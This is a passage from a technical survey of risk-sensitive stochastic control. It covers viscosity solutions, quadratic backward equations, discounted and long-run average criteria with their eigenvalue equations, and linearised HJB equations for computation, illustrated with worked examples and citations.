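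When the noise is uncontrolled, the substitution φ = exp(θV) removes the quadratic term. With compact controls and bounded b and ℓ, the remaining nonlinear term, inf_u{b·∇φ + θℓφ}, grows only linearly in φ and ∇φ. With unbounded controls, the substitution may replace one quadratic term with another. For example, if dX = u dt + σ dW and the effort term in ℓ is ½u², minimising over u gives −φ_x²/(2θφ), which is quadratic in φ_x.

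If the effort cost is instead |u|^m/m with m > 1, the minimum over u contributes −|V_x|^q/q to the equation for V, where q = m/(m − 1). For m = 1.5 this term is cubic and outgrows the risk penalty. As m approaches 1, q tends to infinity, and at m = 1 the minimum is −∞ wherever the slope is steeper than 1. The cost must therefore grow faster than linearly in u. Zawisza (2024), in *Bellman equation for risk-sensitive control with superlinear cost*, announced a classical solution for risk-sensitive problems of this kind, with a finite horizon, an unbounded control set and control of the drift only.

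Unbounded state costs raise the separate problem that φ may be infinite. Chaintron's main theorem allows costs that are Lipschitz in the state, so that they grow at most linearly. The equation is

v_t + ½ tr(σσᵀD²v) + b₀·∇v − ½|σᵀ∇v|² + f = 0,

with b₀, σ, f and the terminal value Lipschitz, σ bounded and noise in every direction. Chaintron proves that there is exactly one smooth solution of linear growth, and that its gradient is bounded.

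The theorem is about expected costs, but a change of scale extends it to some risk-sensitive problems. If the drift is b₀ + σu and the running cost is f + ½|u|², the gradient terms in the risk-sensitive equation add up to −½(1 − θ)|σᵀ∇V|². For θ ≠ 1, multiplying V by 1 − θ gives Chaintron's equation with f replaced by (1 − θ)f, which is still Lipschitz. At θ = 1 the equation is linear. These problems therefore have a smooth solution for every θ and every finite horizon, with a bounded control u = −σᵀ∇V. The linear-quadratic problem broke down because its costs grow quadratically.

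### Viscosity solutions

If V has a kink, we might ask only that it satisfy the equation wherever it has derivatives. Without noise this is too weak. The fleeing cart has the equation V_t − |V_x| = 0. With s = T − t for the time remaining, consider

U = 2|x| − 2s for |x| ≤ s/3, and U = −|x| − s elsewhere.

U is continuous, has the right terminal value, and satisfies the equation everywhere except at its kinks. But at x = 0 it equals −2s, which would require the cart to end at distance 2s, and the cart's speed is at most 1.

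The definition of a viscosity solution excludes U by testing the equation at the kinks. For a smooth function φ, write

F[φ] = φ_t + inf_u{Lᵘφ + ℓ + (θ/2)|σᵀ∇φ|²}.

A smooth φ touches V from above at a point if φ = V there and φ ≥ V nearby. Touching from below means the same with φ ≤ V. A continuous function V with V(T,x) = g(x) is a viscosity solution if, at every point before T,

- F[φ] ≥ 0 for every smooth φ that touches V from above (V is then a subsolution), and
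- F[φ] ≤ 0 for every smooth φ that touches V from below (V is then a supersolution).

Where V is smooth, V itself is one of the test functions in both conditions, so F[V] = 0.

The true value function of the cart passes the test at x = 0. Any smooth function φ that touches it from above there has φ_t = 1 and a slope p between −1 and 1, so F[φ] = 1 − |p| ≥ 0, as required. The kink points upwards, so no smooth function can touch it from below, and the condition for those functions holds automatically. U fails the test because its kink at 0 points downwards, which allows the smooth function φ = −2s to touch it from below with slope zero. This gives F[φ] = 2, but a function touching from below must have F[φ] ≤ 0.

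### Why the value function is the only one

The earlier derivation of the HJB equation needed V to be smooth so that Itô's formula could apply. With test functions, Itô's formula applies to φ instead. Suppose φ touches V from above at (t,x). Hold the control at v for a short time, stopping if the state leaves the neighbourhood where φ ≥ V. Dynamic programming gives

exp(θφ(t,x)) = exp(θV(t,x)) ≤ E[exp(θ∫ℓ) exp(θV)] ≤ E[exp(θ∫ℓ) exp(θφ)],

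where the last two expectations evaluate V and φ at the end of the interval. From here the calculation is the same as before and gives F[φ] ≥ 0.

The other condition follows by contradiction. If φ touches V from below at (t,x) and F[φ] > 0 there, then the expression inside the infimum stays above a positive constant near (t,x) for every control. Every control would then do worse than V(t,x) by a fixed margin, but by dynamic programming, some controls come arbitrarily close to V(t,x).

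Uniqueness comes from a comparison theorem, which states that a subsolution U never exceeds a supersolution W. A viscosity solution is both, so any two solutions are each at most the other and therefore equal. If U and W are smooth, consider the point where U − W is largest. Their gradients agree there and U curves upwards no more than W, which (after a small adjustment in time) contradicts the two inequalities. If they have kinks, one instead maximises U(t,x) − W(t,y) − |x − y|²/(2ε) over pairs of points. The quadratic penalty serves as a test function for both U and W, and the two points merge as ε tends to zero.

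Comparison requires limits on how fast the coefficients and the solutions grow. Without them, an equation can have more than one solution. The equation for the process dX = X² dW from the verification section has two smooth solutions with terminal value x, namely φ = x and the true mean of X(T).

Dong and Shi report a theorem by Moon (2021) that, for bounded Lipschitz costs and compact controls, V is a viscosity solution for every positive θ and the only one when θ is below some threshold. Dong and Shi relate this threshold to breakdown, but bounded costs always have a finite certainty equivalent. The standard comparison theorem should apply at any θ after the substitution φ = exp(θV), because ℓ is bounded. The threshold therefore seems to come from Moon's more general setting, where the running cost can depend on the certainty equivalent.

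### The backward equation

For a fixed control, the certainty equivalent Y of the remaining cost satisfies the backward equation from the derivation section,

dY = −(ℓ + (θ/2)|Z|²) ds + Z·dW, with Y(T) = g(X(T)).

where Z = σᵀ∇V if the control is optimal and V is smooth. The equation still makes sense when V has a kink, but not every pair of processes (Y,Z) that solves it gives the certainty equivalent. For any solution, M(s) = exp(θ∫ₜˢ ℓ dr + θY(s)) is a local martingale, and Y is the certainty equivalent if M is a true martingale.

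If M is only a local martingale, Y can differ from the certainty equivalent, as a version of the doubling strategy shows. Suppose θ = 1 and the cost is always zero. Let M be a positive local martingale that starts at 2, fluctuates faster and faster as T approaches, and is stopped when it reaches 1, which happens before T with probability one. Then Y = log M solves the equation with Y(T) = 0, but Y starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the certainty equivalent of a zero cost is 0.

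The theory of these equations consists largely of conditions that exclude such solutions. The original results assume that the drift is Lipschitz in Z, so they do not cover a |Z|² term. Kobylanski (2000) proved existence, uniqueness and a comparison theorem for general equations with quadratic growth in Z, but only for bounded terminal values. El Karoui and Hamadène (2003) used the quadratic equation to describe the exponential criterion.

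*BSDE with quadratic growth and unbounded terminal value* (Briand and Hu, 2006) replaces the assumption that the terminal value is bounded with the weaker assumption that it has a finite exponential moment. Briand and Hu cap the terminal value at n and solve the capped problem with Kobylanski's theorem. They find a bound on Y that does not depend on n, stop the process when that bound reaches a fixed level, and let n grow. For the risk-sensitive equation with non-negative costs, the required moment is E[exp(θC)], so a solution exists whenever the certainty equivalent is finite.

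That paper left uniqueness open. Two years later, Briand and Hu, in *Quadratic BSDEs with convex generators and unbounded terminal conditions*, proved it for drifts that are convex or concave in Z, as (θ/2)|Z|² is. They compare two solutions by estimating Y − aY′ for a < 1, which lets them use convexity, and then let a tend to 1. Their result needs exponential moments of every order. This excludes even the cart with its motor off, whose quadratic cost has exponential moments only up to a finite order. Delbaen, Hu and Richou (2013), in *On the uniqueness of solutions to quadratic BSDEs with convex generators*, lowered the requirement to the moment of order θ itself if the drift is strongly convex. (|Z|² is.)

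Optimising over controls can destroy convexity in Z. For example, if the fleeing cart has noise of intensity 1, the drift for the optimal Y contains −|Z| + (θ/2)Z², which is neither convex nor concave. When costs are bounded, Kobylanski's theorem does not require convexity. For unbounded costs, *On the uniqueness of solutions to quadratic BSDEs with non-convex generators* (2024) allows a non-convex part that is bounded or grows sublinearly in Z.

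### Policies without a gradient

Zawisza (2025) remarks in *Stochastic exit-time control on the half-line over a finite horizon* that viscosity theory is not useful for finding optimal strategies, and therefore proves that a classical solution exists. The candidate policy minimises an expression containing ∇V, and also D²V if the control affects the noise, but a viscosity solution may not have these derivatives.

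Without noise, the control we choose at a single point where the policy is undefined can change the cost. For the fleeing cart, the gradient gives full speed left for x < 0 and full speed right for x > 0, but doesn't determine the control at x = 0. If we choose u = 0 there, which seems a natural compromise, a cart that starts at 0 stays there for the whole run and ends with cost 0 instead of −T. With noise, the cart would leave 0 at once and the choice would not matter.

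If the control does not affect the noise, the policy depends only on ∇V, so a verification theorem should not need second derivatives. Gozzi and Russo (2006), in *Verification Theorems for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, prove one for expected costs that requires V to be continuous in time and to have one continuous derivative in the state. They use a generalisation of Itô's formula for such functions, and give an example in which V has a continuous first derivative but no continuous second one. Other verification theorems need only a continuous V and also cover controlled noise, but Gozzi and Russo point out that they place stronger conditions on the coefficients and the candidate control. Dong and Shi leave a risk-sensitive verification theorem of this kind to future work.

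### The maximum principle

Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that an optimal control must satisfy along its own path, without using V at other states. In place of ∇V it uses an adjoint process p(s), which measures how a small shift in the state at time s would change the certainty equivalent if the controller kept to the same control process. With one state variable and one source of noise,

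dp = −(b_x p + ℓ_x + σ_x q + θZ(σ_x p + q)) ds + q dW, with p(T) = g_x(X(T)).

The terms with θ come from a change of probability law. Differentiating (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] with respect to the starting state gives the mean of the derivative of C, weighted by exp(θC)/E[exp(θC)]. This weight is the density of the worst-case law in the game. The equation for p is therefore the ordinary adjoint equation under that law, where the noise has the extra drift w = θZ. If the control affects only the drift, then by the maximum principle the optimal control minimises p·b + ℓ at almost every time. The HJB equation gives the same rule with ∇V in place of p.

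When V is smooth enough, the two agree: Dong and Shi (2025), in *Relationship between Maximum Principle and Dynamic Programming Principle*, prove that p = ∇V and q = D²Vσ along the optimal path. Their 2026 paper covers value functions with kinks. It uses a second adjoint process, Γ(s), which measures the second-order effect of a shift. For bounded costs and coefficients with two well-behaved derivatives in the state, Dong and Shi prove that along an optimal path

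V(s,X + h) ≤ V(s,X) + p(s)h + ½Γ(s)h² + terms smaller than h².

So p and Γ are the slope and curvature of a parabola that touches V from above, up to smaller terms. This is because the original optimal control is still available from a shifted starting point but may no longer be the best, so its cost is at least V, with equality when the shift is zero. This cost varies smoothly with the shift, even if V does not, and p and Γ are its first two derivatives. Most of the proof goes into estimating the error of this expansion, because the backward equation is quadratic in Z.

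They also prove that any parabola touching V from below at such a point must have slope p(s) there. An optimal path can therefore run along a kink that points upwards, like those in the examples above, but not along one that points downwards.

In the example with the frozen state, Dong and Shi take freezing as the optimal control for the path that stays at 0 and find p(s) = 1 − k(T − s), the slope of V on the right. But letting the state move is also optimal at 0, because the noise vanishes there and both controls have zero cost. Solving the adjoint equation for that control gives p(s) = 1, the slope on the left. V has no gradient at 0, and p depends on which optimal control is used.

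### From a viscosity solution back to a smooth one

Viscosity solutions can also help prove that V is smooth. Davis and Lleo do this for the investment problem in which both asset prices and economic factors can jump. The jump term makes the HJB equation nonlocal, so standard existence theorems for partial differential equations do not apply directly. The exponential substitution removes the quadratic gradient term but leaves the minimisation and the jump integral.

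They first use dynamic programming to show that the exponential value function ψ is a viscosity solution, and they prove separately that it is Lipschitz in the state. Next, they put ψ itself into the integral

∫(ψ(t,x+ξ) − ψ(t,x))ν(dz),

where ξ is the size of the jump in the factors. They then treat the result as a known function of t and x. What remains is an ordinary parabolic equation for an unknown u, and ψ is a viscosity solution of it.

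Classical theory, combined with repeated policy improvement, shows that this ordinary equation has a smooth solution. A smooth solution is also a viscosity solution, and the comparison theorem allows only one, so the smooth solution must be ψ. Taking the logarithm gives a smooth V, and the verification theorem shows that the minimiser is an optimal policy.

The proof assumes that the factors have noise in every direction and that their drift and noise intensity are bounded. The bound on drift excludes the common model in which an interest rate is pulled back toward its average in proportion to its distance from it. Davis and Lleo also assume that prices and factors never jump at the same moment, which rules out a crash that hits share prices and interest rates together.

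## Infinite horizons: discounting and long-run average cost

Many controlled systems have no fixed end date. Their total cost over an infinite horizon is usually infinite, so one either discounts later costs or uses the average cost per unit of time. Throughout, b, σ and ℓ do not depend on time. In the risk-neutral case, both methods then lead to an equation without a time variable and to a policy that depends on the state but not on time. With the exponential criterion, this remains true for the long-run average but not under discounting.

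### Discounting wears down risk aversion

With discount rate δ, the cost of a run is

C = ∫₀^∞ e^(−δt) ℓ(X(t),u(t)) dt.

The part that accrues after time s is e^(−δs)C_s, where C_s is the same integral restarted at s. By the scaling rule CE_θ(aC) = a CE_{aθ}(C),

CE_θ(e^(−δs)C_s) = e^(−δs) CE_{θe^(−δs)}(C_s).

At time s, the controller therefore ranks policies as if its risk parameter were θe^(−δs). This parameter tends to zero as s grows, so the controller approaches risk neutrality.

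A controller with θ = 0.05 prefers a sure cost of 10 to the earlier gamble between 5 and 60. If δ is 5% a year and the same choice comes up 17 years later, the effective parameter is 0.0214, just below the switching point of 0.0216, and the controller takes the gamble. The controller can foresee this change in preference, so its plan is consistent. But a controller that reset its parameter to θ every year would keep abandoning its plan.

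*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) proves that, with bounded discounted rewards, an agent with any smooth, strictly increasing utility, not just an exponential one, eventually ranks its actions as a risk-neutral agent would. Discounting makes the remaining rewards small, and a smooth utility is nearly linear over a small range.

### The discounted equation

Since the risk parameter changes over time, the value function must include it as a variable. Let ψ(θ,x) be the smallest attainable E[exp(θC)] from state x. Then

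ψ(θ,x) = inf E[ exp(θ∫₀ʰ e^(−δr)ℓ dr) ψ(θe^(−δh),X(h)) ].

Over a short time h, the parameter falls by about δθh, which adds a term −δθψ_θ to the usual calculation:

−δθψ_θ + inf_u{Lᵘψ + θℓψ} = 0, with ψ(0,x) = 1.

Now substitute ψ = exp(θV). The derivative with respect to θ is ψ_θ = ψ(V + θ ∂V/∂θ), and dividing by θψ gives

δV + δθ ∂V/∂θ = inf_u{LᵘV + ℓ + (θ/2)|σᵀ∇V|²}.

Lefebvre and Crevecoeur (2021) derive the equation in this form in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control for Infinite Horizon Problem Formulations*. They call the optimal policy stationary, but the minimising u depends on θ as well as x, so the control at time t is π(θe^(−δt),X(t)).

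In this equation θ has the role that time has in a finite-horizon problem. At θ = 0 it reduces to the ordinary discounted HJB equation, and it is solved from there for increasing θ up to the desired value. Finding the policy for one risk parameter therefore requires the value function for every smaller one.

Ghosh and Saha prove a verification theorem for Markov chains. They assume that the ψ equation has a bounded solution that is smooth in θ and tends to 1 uniformly as θ tends to zero. The proof follows the finite-horizon argument, with this limit in place of the terminal condition. Proving that a smooth solution exists was much harder than over a finite horizon, and they first had to construct one in a weaker sense.

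The earlier scalar linear-quadratic example, with dX = u dt + dW and ℓ = ½x² + ½u², shows how fast the policy changes. With V = ½Π(θ)x² + c(θ), the equation gives

δΠ + δθΠ′ = 1 − (1 − θ)Π²,

and the control is −Π(θe^(−δt))x. For θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the gain starts at 1.76. It is 1.19 after 6.9 units of time, when the effective parameter has halved, and 1.05 after 13.9. Its limit, 0.95, is the gain of a risk-neutral controller.

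Here the gain never quite stops changing, but with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy becomes stationary after a finite number of steps. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove this in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*. For any two stationary policies, the difference between their certainty equivalents is an analytic function of θ, so it cannot keep changing sign as θ approaches zero. There are only finitely many such policies, so one of them is best for all small enough θ. The controller can switch to it permanently once discounting has brought the effective parameter into that range. Earlier work had stated this result, but Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner found several steps of the earlier proof difficult to verify and gave a new one.

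### A criterion with a fixed risk parameter

Hansen and Sargent (2014), in *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control*, object that under plain discounting the effects of the risk parameter "wear off" and the decision rules vary with time. Their remedy is to define the value recursively. Over a short step h,

V(x) = inf{ ℓh + e^(−δh) CE_θ(V(X(h))) },

with the same θ at every step. The certainty equivalents are nested inside one another, with a discount between each pair. Letting h go to zero gives

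δV = inf_u{LᵘV + ℓ + (θ/2)|σᵀ∇V|²}.

The ∂V/∂θ term disappears, so θ is constant again and the policy is stationary. In the scalar example the equation becomes δΠ = 1 − (1 − θ)Π², and for θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 the gain is 2 at all times.

Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, puts the discount factor inside the certainty equivalent, as CE_θ(e^(−δh)V). This amounts to using Hansen and Sargent's criterion with θe^(−δh) in place of θ, a difference that disappears in continuous time. In one of Vitale's applications, a risk-averse monopolist facing random demand always produces more than a risk-neutral one, because a larger supply makes future profits less variable, though also smaller.

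The nested criterion expresses a different preference from the plain, or static, criterion. Suppose that a fair coin decides between a cost of 0 and a cost of 100, payable at a date when the discount factor is ½, and let θ = 0.02. If the toss takes place today, both criteria give a certainty equivalent of 31.0. If it takes place on the payment date, the static criterion still gives 31.0, because the discounted cost has the same distribution, but the nested criterion gives 35.8. A controller with nested preferences would therefore pay 4.8 to learn the result early, even if it could not act on the information. Kupper and Schachermayer's uniqueness theorem does not apply to the nested criterion, because the criterion violates law invariance.

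The static criterion is suitable when the distribution of the total discounted cost matters. The nested criterion is easier to compute and gives a policy that is easier to run, but it can favor accepting worse performance in exchange for useless information, which is hard to justify for a machine.

*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two criteria in discrete time with bounded rewards. Taking a certainty equivalent never increases the largest difference between two value functions, and discounting shrinks it, so the nested recursion is a contraction with exactly one solution. For a fixed policy and small θ, the paper bounds the gap between the nested and static values by a constant times |θ|.

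In continuous time, one can compute this gap to first order. Let v(t) be the expected rate at which the risk-neutral value function accumulates variance under the policy. The static risk premium is (θ/2)∫e^(−2δt)v(t) dt, and the nested premium is (θ/2)∫e^(−δt)v(t) dt. If v is constant, the nested premium is twice the static one.

Breakdown can still occur under either kind of discounting when costs are unbounded. In the scalar example with δ = 0.1, the nested value is infinite for θ above 1 + δ²/4 = 1.0025. The static value remains finite up to about θ = 1.26, because its effective parameter soon falls below 1.

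### The long-run average and its eigenvalue equation

Instead of discounting, one can minimise the growth rate

Λ = lim (1/(θT)) log E[exp(θ∫₀ᵀ ℓ dt)] as T → ∞,

with the upper limit if the limit does not exist. In a stable system, the average cost over a long run settles to a constant, so there might seem to be no risk left to avoid. But the criterion takes the certainty equivalent of the total cost before dividing by T. The variance of the total grows in proportion to T, so for small θ the risk premium in Λ is θ/2 times the variance per unit of time.

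To find the equation, suppose that over a long horizon the value function is close to

V(t,x) = Λ(T − t) + W(x).

The first term is the cost that accumulates from any starting point, and W measures the advantage or disadvantage of starting at x. Substituting this into the finite-horizon HJB equation gives

Λ = inf_u{LᵘW + ℓ + (θ/2)|σᵀ∇W|²}.

The unknown is now a pair (W,Λ), and W is determined only up to an added constant. In exponential form, with ψ = exp(θW),

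inf_u{Lᵘψ + θℓψ} = θΛψ.

For a fixed policy, this means that ψ is a positive eigenfunction of the operator L + θℓ, with eigenvalue θΛ. Minimising over u makes the eigenvalue problem nonlinear.

On an unbounded state space, there can be infinitely many positive eigenfunctions with different eigenvalues, and only one of those eigenvalues gives the cost. This difficulty doesn't arise for a finite discrete-time Markov chain that can get from any state to any other. For such a chain, Biswas and Borkar recall that θΛ is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Pᵢⱼexp(θℓ(i)). By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, no other eigenvalue has a positive eigenvector.

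### An example with two quadratic solutions

Let dX = −X dt + dW, with no control, and let ℓ = ½x². The equation is

Λ = ½W″ − xW′ + ½x² + (θ/2)(W′)².

Substituting W = ½kx² gives θk² − 2k + 1 = 0 and Λ = k/2. For θ = 0.75, the roots are k = 2/3 and k = 2, so Λ is 1/3 or 1. Only one of these values can be the true cost.

We can tell them apart by how the state behaves under the law that the eigenfunction defines. This is the worst-case law from the game against a disturbance, with the extra drift θσσᵀ∇W, and the state under it is called the tilted process.

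| W | Λ | Drift of the tilted process | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/3 | 1/3 | −x/2 | Returns to 0 and has a stationary distribution |
| x² | 1 | x/2 | Runs away exponentially |

Both solutions satisfy the exact identity

E[exp(θ∫₀ᵀ ℓ dt)] = exp(θΛT + θW(x)) Ẽ[exp(−θW(X(T)))],

where Ẽ is the mean under the tilted law. For the first solution, the tilted process settles down, so the last factor tends to a positive constant, and the growth rate is Λ = 1/3. For the second, the tilted process runs away and the last factor decays like exp(−T/2). The product then grows like exp(0.75T − 0.5T) = exp(T/4), which again corresponds to a cost of 0.75⁻¹ × ¼ = 1/3 per unit of time.

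The value Λ = 1 is the long-run average for a different problem, one that adds a terminal cost of X(T)². The certainty equivalent of the whole run is then exactly x² + T, and rare paths that end far from 0 dominate the mean, however long the run. An unbounded terminal cost can therefore change the long-run average.

At θ = 1 the two solutions merge, and for larger θ the equation for k has no real root. The opponent in the game can then gain without limit, as in the earlier examples of breakdown, because holding the state at distance R adds ½R² per unit of time to the cost and incurs a penalty of only R²/(2θ). The long-run cost is infinite, and the finite-horizon cost breaks down when the horizon reaches a finite length, which is 5.4 for θ = 1.25.

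### Kaise and Sheu's classification

Kaise and Sheu (2006), in *On the Structure of Solutions of Ergodic Type Bellman Equation*, show that this pattern is general. They study equations in which the terms quadratic in ∇W add up to a positive quantity, as in the example. Noise must act in every direction, and there must be a smooth trial function W₀ that makes the right-hand side of the equation tend to −∞ far from the origin. (In the example, W₀ = ½x² works.) Under these assumptions there is a number Λ* such that:

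- the equation has a smooth solution exactly when Λ ≥ Λ*,
- for Λ = Λ*, W is unique up to a constant and the tilted process is ergodic, meaning that it settles into a stationary distribution,
- for every Λ > Λ*, the tilted process is transient, meaning that it eventually leaves every bounded region for good.

The example has Λ* = 1/3, and the solution with Λ = 1 is one of a continuum that the quadratic guess mostly misses.

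The existence proof solves the equation on larger and larger balls and takes a limit, using a bound on ∇W that does not depend on the size of the ball. A solution for one Λ satisfies the equation for any larger Λ as an inequality, which is enough to construct a solution for the larger value. To prove transience, Kaise and Sheu bound the probability that the tilted process is in a given bounded region at time t. The bound decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to Λ − Λ*. In the example, the bound decays like exp(−t/2), the same rate as the probability itself.

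A common way to select a solution is to limit how fast W may grow. Both solutions in the example grow quadratically, so such a limit would have to specify the coefficient as well as the power of x.

In the controlled scalar example, minimising over u leaves the quadratic term −½(1 − θ)(W′)². For θ < 1 this term is negative, and solutions exist exactly when Λ ≤ Λ*. The right solution now has the largest Λ rather than the smallest, Λ* = 1/(2√(1 − θ)), so choosing the smallest Λ is not a safe rule. In both cases, the tilted process is stable for the right solution. Kaise and Sheu do not prove that Λ* is the optimal cost, which requires a verification theorem.

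### Letting the discount rate go to zero

In the risk-neutral theory, the standard way to solve the average-cost problem is to solve the discounted one and let δ go to zero, since δV then tends to the average cost. The nested criterion has the same property, and Biswas and Borkar describe several existence proofs that use it.

The static criterion has a different limit. When δ is small, the effective parameter falls so slowly that the state settles at each level, and δV tends to the average of Λ over all risk parameters between 0 and θ. In the uncontrolled example at θ = 0.75, this average is 0.283, compared with a long-run cost of 0.333. One can still recover the eigenvalue equation, because the whole left-hand side, δV + δθ ∂V/∂θ, tends to Λ(θ). Biswas and Borkar report a similar proof for problems with periodic coefficients.

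*Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024) studies when a policy from the discounted problem is also optimal for the long-run average, once the discount factor is close enough to 1. One has to take the rule that is optimal at time 0 and use it forever, because the discounted policy changes over time and following those changes can make the long-run cost infinite. In the controlled example with θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the discounted policy's gain falls towards 0.95. A constant gain of k has a finite long-run cost only if θ ≤ k²/(1 + k²), which is 0.475 for k = 0.95. The discounted policy therefore has an infinite long-run cost at θ = 0.8, whereas the best constant gain, 2.24, has a cost of 1.12.

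### What verification requires

Over a finite horizon, the terminal condition fixes the solution. Here the corresponding calculation shows only that

E[exp(θ∫₀ᵀ ℓ dt) ψ(X(T))] ≥ exp(θΛT) ψ(x)

for every control, with equality for the minimiser. To obtain a statement about the cost itself, one must remove ψ(X(T)) from the left-hand side, and this factor can grow or shrink exponentially if the state runs away.

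Even for a system with no cost, the equation can give the wrong long-run cost. Let dX = dt + dW and ℓ = 0. The true long-run cost is 0, but W = rx solves the equation with Λ = r + θr²/2 for every r, and the smallest of these values is −1/(2θ). Kaise and Sheu's assumption fails here because no trial function W₀ exists.

One remedy is uniform stability, which means that the system returns towards the centre whatever the controller does. The usual test is a Lyapunov function, a positive function 𝒱 that tends to decrease when the state is far out. For unbounded costs, the condition in Biswas and Borkar's survey is that, outside a bounded set,

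Lᵘ𝒱 ≤ −h(x)𝒱 for every u,

and that h(x) − θ max_u ℓ(x,u) tends to infinity with |x|. The pull back towards the centre must thus outweigh the exponential growth that the cost produces. In the uncontrolled example, 𝒱 = exp(x²/2) gives h = ½x² − ½, and the condition holds exactly when θ < 1. Under this condition, if noise acts in every direction and the set of controls is compact, ψ is unique up to a constant factor. A stationary policy is then optimal if and only if it attains the minimum at almost every x.

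Assuming uniform stability excludes any system that a bad controller could destabilise. Arapostathis and Biswas (2016), in *Infinite horizon risk-sensitive control of diffusions without any blanket stability assumptions*, put a condition on the running cost instead. The cost is near-monotone relative to Λ if, for some ε > 0, the states where min_u ℓ(x,u) ≤ Λ + ε form a bounded set. Outside that set, every action has a running cost above Λ + ε, so a policy that lets the state escape to infinity cannot achieve an average cost of Λ. If the condition holds when Λ is the lowest average cost that stationary policies can attain, the equation has a solution, and any policy that attains the minimum in the equation stabilises the system and is optimal among stationary policies.

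To show that no time-varying or history-dependent control does better, Arapostathis and Biswas also assume that b, σ and ℓ are bounded and that any outward drift dies away at large distances. The bound on ℓ is needed because, when the drift is bounded, the opponent in the game can hold the state at any distance with a push of limited size, so an unbounded cost generally makes Λ infinite. Their uniqueness result also requires that adding a non-negative, non-zero cost that vanishes at large distances always raises the optimal Λ, which Biswas and Borkar remark is not easy to verify.

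### Stability in one region, high cost in the other

Some systems satisfy neither condition everywhere. Anugu and Pang's example is a service network with three job classes and two server pools, in the limit of many servers and heavy traffic. The state is the scaled deviation of each class from its normal level. If the costs come from queues and idle servers, they depend on the total deviation, which can be small when a large surplus in one class offsets a large deficit in another. Nobody has yet proved that the network is uniformly stable.

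Their theorem divides the state space into two parts. In the first part, K, the cost tends to infinity with |x|. In the second part the system is stable in the exponential sense. One Lyapunov function 𝒱 ≥ 1 must connect them:

Lᵘ𝒱 ≤ (C₁ − h)𝒱 outside K, and Lᵘ𝒱 ≤ (C₂ + C₃θℓ)𝒱 inside K,

where h tends to infinity and C₃ < 1. So 𝒱 may increase inside K, but more slowly than the exponential of the cost. In the risk-neutral version of this theory one can rescale the functions to remove such constants. Here a constant factor in the exponent can make a finite expectation infinite, so C₃ has to be below 1. Anugu and Pang also assume that at least one stationary policy has a finite cost, and in the network they exhibit a constant policy that does.

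When the control set is compact and uncontrolled noise acts in every direction, they prove that the eigenvalue equation has exactly one positive solution with ψ(0) = 1 for the optimal Λ. A stationary policy is optimal if and only if it attains the minimum in this equation almost everywhere, and no admissible control, stationary or not, does better. The last statement was new even when the cost tends to infinity in every direction.

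The proof starts by adding to the cost a small multiple ε of a function that tends to infinity everywhere. This function is built from h and ℓ so that the new cost is finite for every policy whose original cost is finite. The relative-entropy formula then expresses a policy's cost as the opponent's best average payoff in the game against a disturbance.

That formula holds for each finite T, but Anugu and Pang need it in the limit as T goes to infinity, and a stable system may become unstable when the opponent pushes it. They show that nearly optimal pushes still keep the state in a bounded region most of the time, because the penalty for the pushes and the added cost are both bounded. They can therefore exchange the limit with the supremum and consider only pushes that depend on the current state.

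The remaining problem is a game with an ordinary average cost, which is linear in the fraction of time spent in each state. By known theorems for such games, the minimum and maximum can be taken in either order. It is enough to consider opponents who stop pushing the system outside a large ball, where its own behaviour then determines what happens. Finally, as ε goes to zero, the optimal costs and the costs of individual policies converge to the original ones.

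The game also explains why memory does not help the controller. If the push is fixed, nearly optimal and dependent only on the state, the controller faces an ordinary average-cost problem, in which stationary policies do as well as any others. Even a control that uses the whole past therefore has an average cost in that problem of at least Λ minus a small error. Its risk-sensitive cost is the supremum of such averages over all pushes, so it cannot be lower.

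## Computing the value function: linear equations, sampling and learning

Most HJB equations have to be solved numerically. The standard method stores V on a grid of states and works backwards from T in small time steps. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With 100 grid points per variable and eight bytes per number, three state variables need 8 megabytes and six need 8 terabytes. A drone has twelve state variables (position, orientation and their rates of change), which would need 8 × 10²⁴ bytes. Ten points per variable would still mean 10¹² points, and such a coarse grid could miss an obstacle.

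The alternatives replace the grid with simulated or observed paths. They work best on problems where a change of variable makes the HJB equation linear.

### A linear equation for a controlled system

Suppose that the control affects only the drift and has a quadratic cost:

dX = (b + Bu) dt + σ dW, with ℓ = q(t,x) + ½uᵀRu.

The functions b, q and g need not be linear or quadratic. The best control is u = −R⁻¹Bᵀ∇V, as before. It contributes −½∇VᵀBR⁻¹Bᵀ∇V to the equation, while the variance penalty contributes (θ/2)|σᵀ∇V|². Now assume that, for some number λ > 0,

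σσᵀ = λBR⁻¹Bᵀ.

Both terms are then multiples of |σᵀ∇V|², and the equation becomes

V_t + L⁰V + q − (κ/2)|σᵀ∇V|² = 0, with κ = 1/λ − θ,

where L⁰ is the generator without control. This is the risk-sensitive equation for an uncontrolled system with risk parameter −κ, so the usual logarithmic transformation makes it linear. The function Z = exp(−κV) satisfies

Z_t + L⁰Z − κqZ = 0, with Z(T,x) = exp(−κg(x)).

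Let S = ∫ₜᵀ q ds + g(X(T)) be the state cost of an uncontrolled path from x. By the Feynman-Kac formula,

V(t,x) = −(1/κ) log E[exp(−κS)].

If κ = 0, the equation for V is already linear and V = E[S]. Van den Broek and colleagues derived these formulas and showed that risk sensitivity needs no conditions beyond those for expected costs.

The condition on σσᵀ is restrictive. Noise must act in exactly the directions in which the control can push, and must be strongest where control is penalized least. If the objective penalizes a vehicle's second motor four times as heavily as its first at the same speed, vibration in the second direction must have a quarter of the variance. An engineer who cannot change the noise has to choose R to fit it, and may solve a different problem from the intended one. With one control and one source of noise, as for the cart, the condition always holds.

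### What the sign of κ means

In the scalar linear-quadratic example, dX = u dt + dW and ℓ = ½x² + ½u², so λ = 1 and κ = 1 − θ. Without control, X is Brownian motion. If X starts at the origin and runs for time 1, then E[exp(−κS)] = (cosh √κ)^(−1/2) for κ > 0, so V = log(cosh √κ)/(2κ). For κ < 0, cosh √κ becomes cos √|κ|.

| θ | κ | V | What V equals for the uncontrolled cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.217 | Risk-seeking certainty equivalent, parameter −1 |
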